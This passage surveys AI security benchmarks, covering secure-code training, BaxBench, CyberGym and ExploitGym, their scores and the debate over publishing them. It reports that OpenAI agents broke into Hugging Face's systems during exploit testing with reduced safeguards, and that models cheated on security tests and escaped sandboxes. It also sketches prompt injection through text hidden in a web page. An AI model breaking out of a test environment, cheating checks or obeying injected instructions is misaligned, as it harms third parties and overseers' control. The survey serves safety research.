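The first step avoids the search for real security fixes that took up much of the work on SVEN and SafeCoder. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters. The team also tried telling DeepSeek R1 exactly which vulnerabilities to avoid. This was the most effective prompt for a model without the extra training, but the answers it produced were worse training material because they skipped working out what could go wrong.

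SecPI addresses the criticism of the secure rate by using two benchmarks, *CWEval* (2025) and BaxBench, that count only programs that both work and pass security tests. QwQ 32B's score rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval and from about 18% to 22% on BaxBench. Across the four models tested, the average gains were 9.3 percentage points on CWEval and 2.3 on BaxBench.

The gain on BaxBench was small even though the secure share of *working* programs rose by 23 points, as much as on CWEval. BaxBench requires complete server applications, which were so difficult for these models that the team first had to train them on the benchmark's format. When few programs work, making them safer adds little to the total. Some programs may also have stopped working after the security training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a small loss of correctness. On ordinary programming problems, the change ranged from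 a 6.8% drop to a 2% improvement.

SecPI also seems to carry over to new problems better than SafeCoder did. Its training examples were all in Python, but QwQ 32B's score on CWEval tasks in other languages rose by 14 points. In another experiment, the team trained the model only on injection flaws, the family that includes SQL injection, and it also improved on memory errors. Training only on memory errors likewise improved it on injection flaws. The paper gives inconsistent figures for these gains, so their size is less certain than the fact that the model improved.

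## Benchmarks of AI-written code and of AI agents in security

BaxBench, which the SecPI team used, is one of three benchmarks Jingxuan He helped build. The other two test a different skill, attacking existing programs.

### BaxBench: complete server programs

The standard coding tests had become too easy by the time *BaxBench* (2025) appeared at ICML. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, solved over 92% of HumanEval's short problems. *BaxBench* instead tests models on writing the whole back end of a web application, which runs on the server, stores the data and controls who can see it.

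The model receives a written specification and the name of a framework, a ready-made base for building server programs. The benchmark pairs each of 28 applications with each of 14 frameworks, making 392 tasks.

Each program then undergoes functional tests and test attacks. For an online shop, a functional test might check that an item added to a basket stays there, while a test attack might try to open another customer's basket. A program succeeds only if it passes the functional tests and none of the attacks work. A successful attack proves that a flaw is real, which a CodeQL warning does not, but test attacks can miss flaws, as any security check can.

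In the first results, the best model got about 35% of the *BaxBench* tasks fully right. In the results on the benchmark's website, the best model scored 38%, and on average about half of the working programs were insecure. Security requirements made the programs safer but also harder to write, so fewer of them worked.

Later figures often leave out security. Wizwand's *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench*, a collection of published scores, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.8% and GPT-5 at 67.1% in December 2025, but these scores measure only whether programs work. If half of Claude's working programs were still insecure, about 35% of its programs would be both working and secure, the same as the best model's share in the first results. The gap between working and secure code also remained in a different test by Endor Labs, a security vendor, in which agents must fix vulnerabilities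 in real code without breaking it. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced working changes in 59.8% of those tasks and secure ones in 19.0%.

### CyberGym: reproducing known flaws

Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects and that developers had since fixed. In the main task, an agent receives the source code from just before the fix, a runnable copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test repeated attempts and see the results. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

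A script scores each input by running it on the versions of the program from before and after the fix, both with sanitizers enabled. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't. An input that crashes both has triggered either a different flaw or one that the fix did not fully remove, and it does not count as a success.

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, and the main task is Level 1. At Level 0, the hardest, the agent gets no description and must find a flaw by itself. At Levels 2 and 3, it gets more help, up to and including the fix. All the flaws are memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because sanitizers detect these errors reliably. Memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, but CyberGym leaves out most of the web flaws that BaxBench covers.

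The first scores were low. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of the eleven models, at 17.9%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0%. Models fine-tuned for software engineering scored 2% at most.

Some of the failed inputs crashed even the latest version of a program, so the agents had accidentally found flaws that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues identified 10 previously unknown flaws and 17 incomplete fixes this way. They then ran agents on 431 projects without giving them any descriptions and found 25 more unknown flaws. Their stated totals are 34 unknown flaws and 18 incomplete fixes, which don't quite match the sums of these counts. They reported the flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 10 by the time of the paper. These finds are good evidence that the agents had real skill, because no model can have memorised a flaw that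 nobody knew about.

Scores then rose very quickly. The 2026 figures below come from *CyberGym Benchmark*, a page that collects published results, and from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The figures are for Level 1, presumably including those whose source names no level.

| System | Date | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.9% |
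| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 2025 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | 66.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 83.1% |
| Microsoft MDASH (several models combined) | May 2026 | 88.45% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 85.6% |

CyberGym's main task therefore no longer separates the best models. The two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 amounts to about 30 of the 1,507 tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, in which the security company depthfirst calls for harder tests, reports that several companies were claiming more than 90% by August 2026. depthfirst's researchers traced some of the remaining failures to flaws in the benchmark, such as descriptions that did not match the fix. They concluded that the difference between 90% and 95% may have more to do with tuning a system to the test than with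 skill. depthfirst has some interest in saying this because it has built its own benchmark, but the top scores are clearly close together.

The Berkeley group's successor, CyberGym-E2E, asks agents to find a flaw, prove it and fix it, in 920 tasks from 139 projects.

### ExploitGym: from a crash to an attack

Taking control of a program is usually much harder than crashing it. ExploitGym, which appeared in May 2026 and later at NeurIPS, tests whether an agent can turn an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit. Wang and colleagues collected 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

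The agent also receives the source code, the compiled program and a description of the flaw, but normally not the fix. The target program runs in a separate, closed environment that holds a freshly generated secret. The agent can read the secret only by running code with rights it should not have. In the main experiments, the agent had one attempt and two hours.

To succeed, an agent must submit the secret and must have used the flaw it was given. A judging model checks the second condition by reading the record of the attempt, because agents often found an easier flaw. This rule makes the test useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. It also excludes successful attacks that used other flaws, so the table gives counts with and without the rule. The last column shows how many of the successes the agents could repeat after the researchers turned on the usual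 defences, which were off in the main experiment.

| Model | Secret obtained by any flaw | Success with the given flaw | Success with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%, but GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but 45 still succeeded. With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits and showed no clear sign of levelling off.

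Scores on ExploitGym differ far more between models than scores on CyberGym do. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced two thirds of CyberGym's flaws but exploited only 15 of the 898 in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview scored a quarter higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and about ten times as high on ExploitGym. Epoch AI, a research group, found that older security benchmarks did not show the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum.

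Scores on ExploitGym have risen since the paper. OpenAI reported 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Penligent, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4% for the model of that name in September 2026. But these figures are not directly comparable with the paper's. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 was 25.95%, nearly twice what Wang and colleagues measured, and Penligent notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol result came from a longer run.

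The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is also well below 100%, because some of the flaws can crash a program but do nothing worse. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the ExploitGym team's estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra has already solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks, and the benchmark may not separate the best models for much longer.

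There seem to be no public CyberGym or ExploitGym scores yet for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### How AI companies use the benchmarks

Anthropic has used both attack benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym. According to Endor Labs, the launch graph for Fable 5 includes CyberGym. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 includes ExploitGym, on which Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI published scores on both benchmarks for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Microsoft used CyberGym for MDASH. Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.AI also use ExploitGym, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), which is based on an interview with Jingxuan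 He.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic wanted a harder test because, when it released Mythos Preview to a limited group, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to show what the model could do. Anthropic restricted the release mainly because of its own internal tests, and ExploitGym later supported that decision.

### Old flaws and interested testers

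Every flaw in CyberGym and ExploitGym has already been fixed, and a model may have read about it during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues analyzed 139 more recent flaws and found no strong effect of memory. But that analysis covered models from 2025. The newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025, and models trained since then may have seen all of them.

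ExploitGym responds that complete exploits for most of its tasks are not widely available, and that its judge rejects copies of known ones. It also describes a V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited even though the model's training data ended before anyone had reported the flaw. The response is weaker for some of the Linux tasks, which come from a Google programme that archives working exploits with detailed explanations.

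Results on ExploitBench, a separate set of 41 V8 flaws, suggest that a flaw's age can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this set, but noze reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. Part of that drop may be because the new tasks are harder.

The other doubt is whether the testing was independent. The academic authors designed ExploitGym, but Anthropic, whose staff are among the co-authors, ran the trials of its own models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mention an extra instruction file for Mythos Preview.

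The judging also differed. Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged most results, and people settled disagreements, but a Claude model alone judged the trials that Anthropic ran. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly approved 2 of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw, while the OpenAI judge made no mistakes. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to change the ranking, though it would have been easy to justify using an outside judge.

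### The case for publishing

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that writing exploits is a dual-use skill. Defenders can use it to see which flaws are dangerous, decide what to fix first and check whether their protections hold. Attackers can use it to save money and make up for a lack of expertise. Wang and colleagues consider their results necessary for an informed discussion of safeguards, which they say must involve many more people than themselves. Cheng and colleagues add that misjudging a model has worse consequences as models improve, and they want more public benchmarks of this kind.

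This is a reasonable case for measuring the skill, and the team lowers the risk by using flaws that already have fixes. The case for making the tasks public is less clear because, as depthfirst points out, developers optimise their systems for any benchmark that is fixed and open. Optimising for BaxBench should lead to safer code, but optimising for ExploitGym would lead to models that are better at writing exploits.

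### Lowered safeguards and the July 2026 incident

The main ExploitGym scores come from models tested with their usual safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before it had used any tools. The 120 successes therefore measure the model's capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and organisations have to apply for Mythos.

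Some models also refused tasks when the filters were off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 23 times, so their scores may slightly understate their ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on the ExploitGym benchmark with reduced safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account to make clear that the benchmark's maintainers had taken no part.

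Jingxuan He told his interviewer that the team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect them. Models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but only inside the test environment. The problem is not limited to one company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its security tests. He called for more secure testing software and, eventually, "formal guarantees" that AI cannot attack the programs people rely on. ExploitGym's judge can reject a dishonest solution, but keeping an agent inside the test environment is up to whoever runs the test.

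### When an agent's action is a breach

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) defines a security breach by its context, meaning who asked for the action, for what task and with which data, because the same command can be correct in a test and a break-in elsewhere. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. *Task alignment* means that the agent pursues only that goal. *Action alignment* means that each step serves the goal, so the agent may buy tofu but not a gift card. *Source authorization* means that the agent takes instructions from the user and not from text hidden in a recipe blog. *Data isolation* means that the agent does not pass the user's private details to anyone who lacks permission to see them. An action is secure only if it meets all four conditions. Checking them requires knowing which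 text caused the agent to act, and Siu and colleagues treat a perfect check of that kind as a theoretical ideal that real defences can only approximate.
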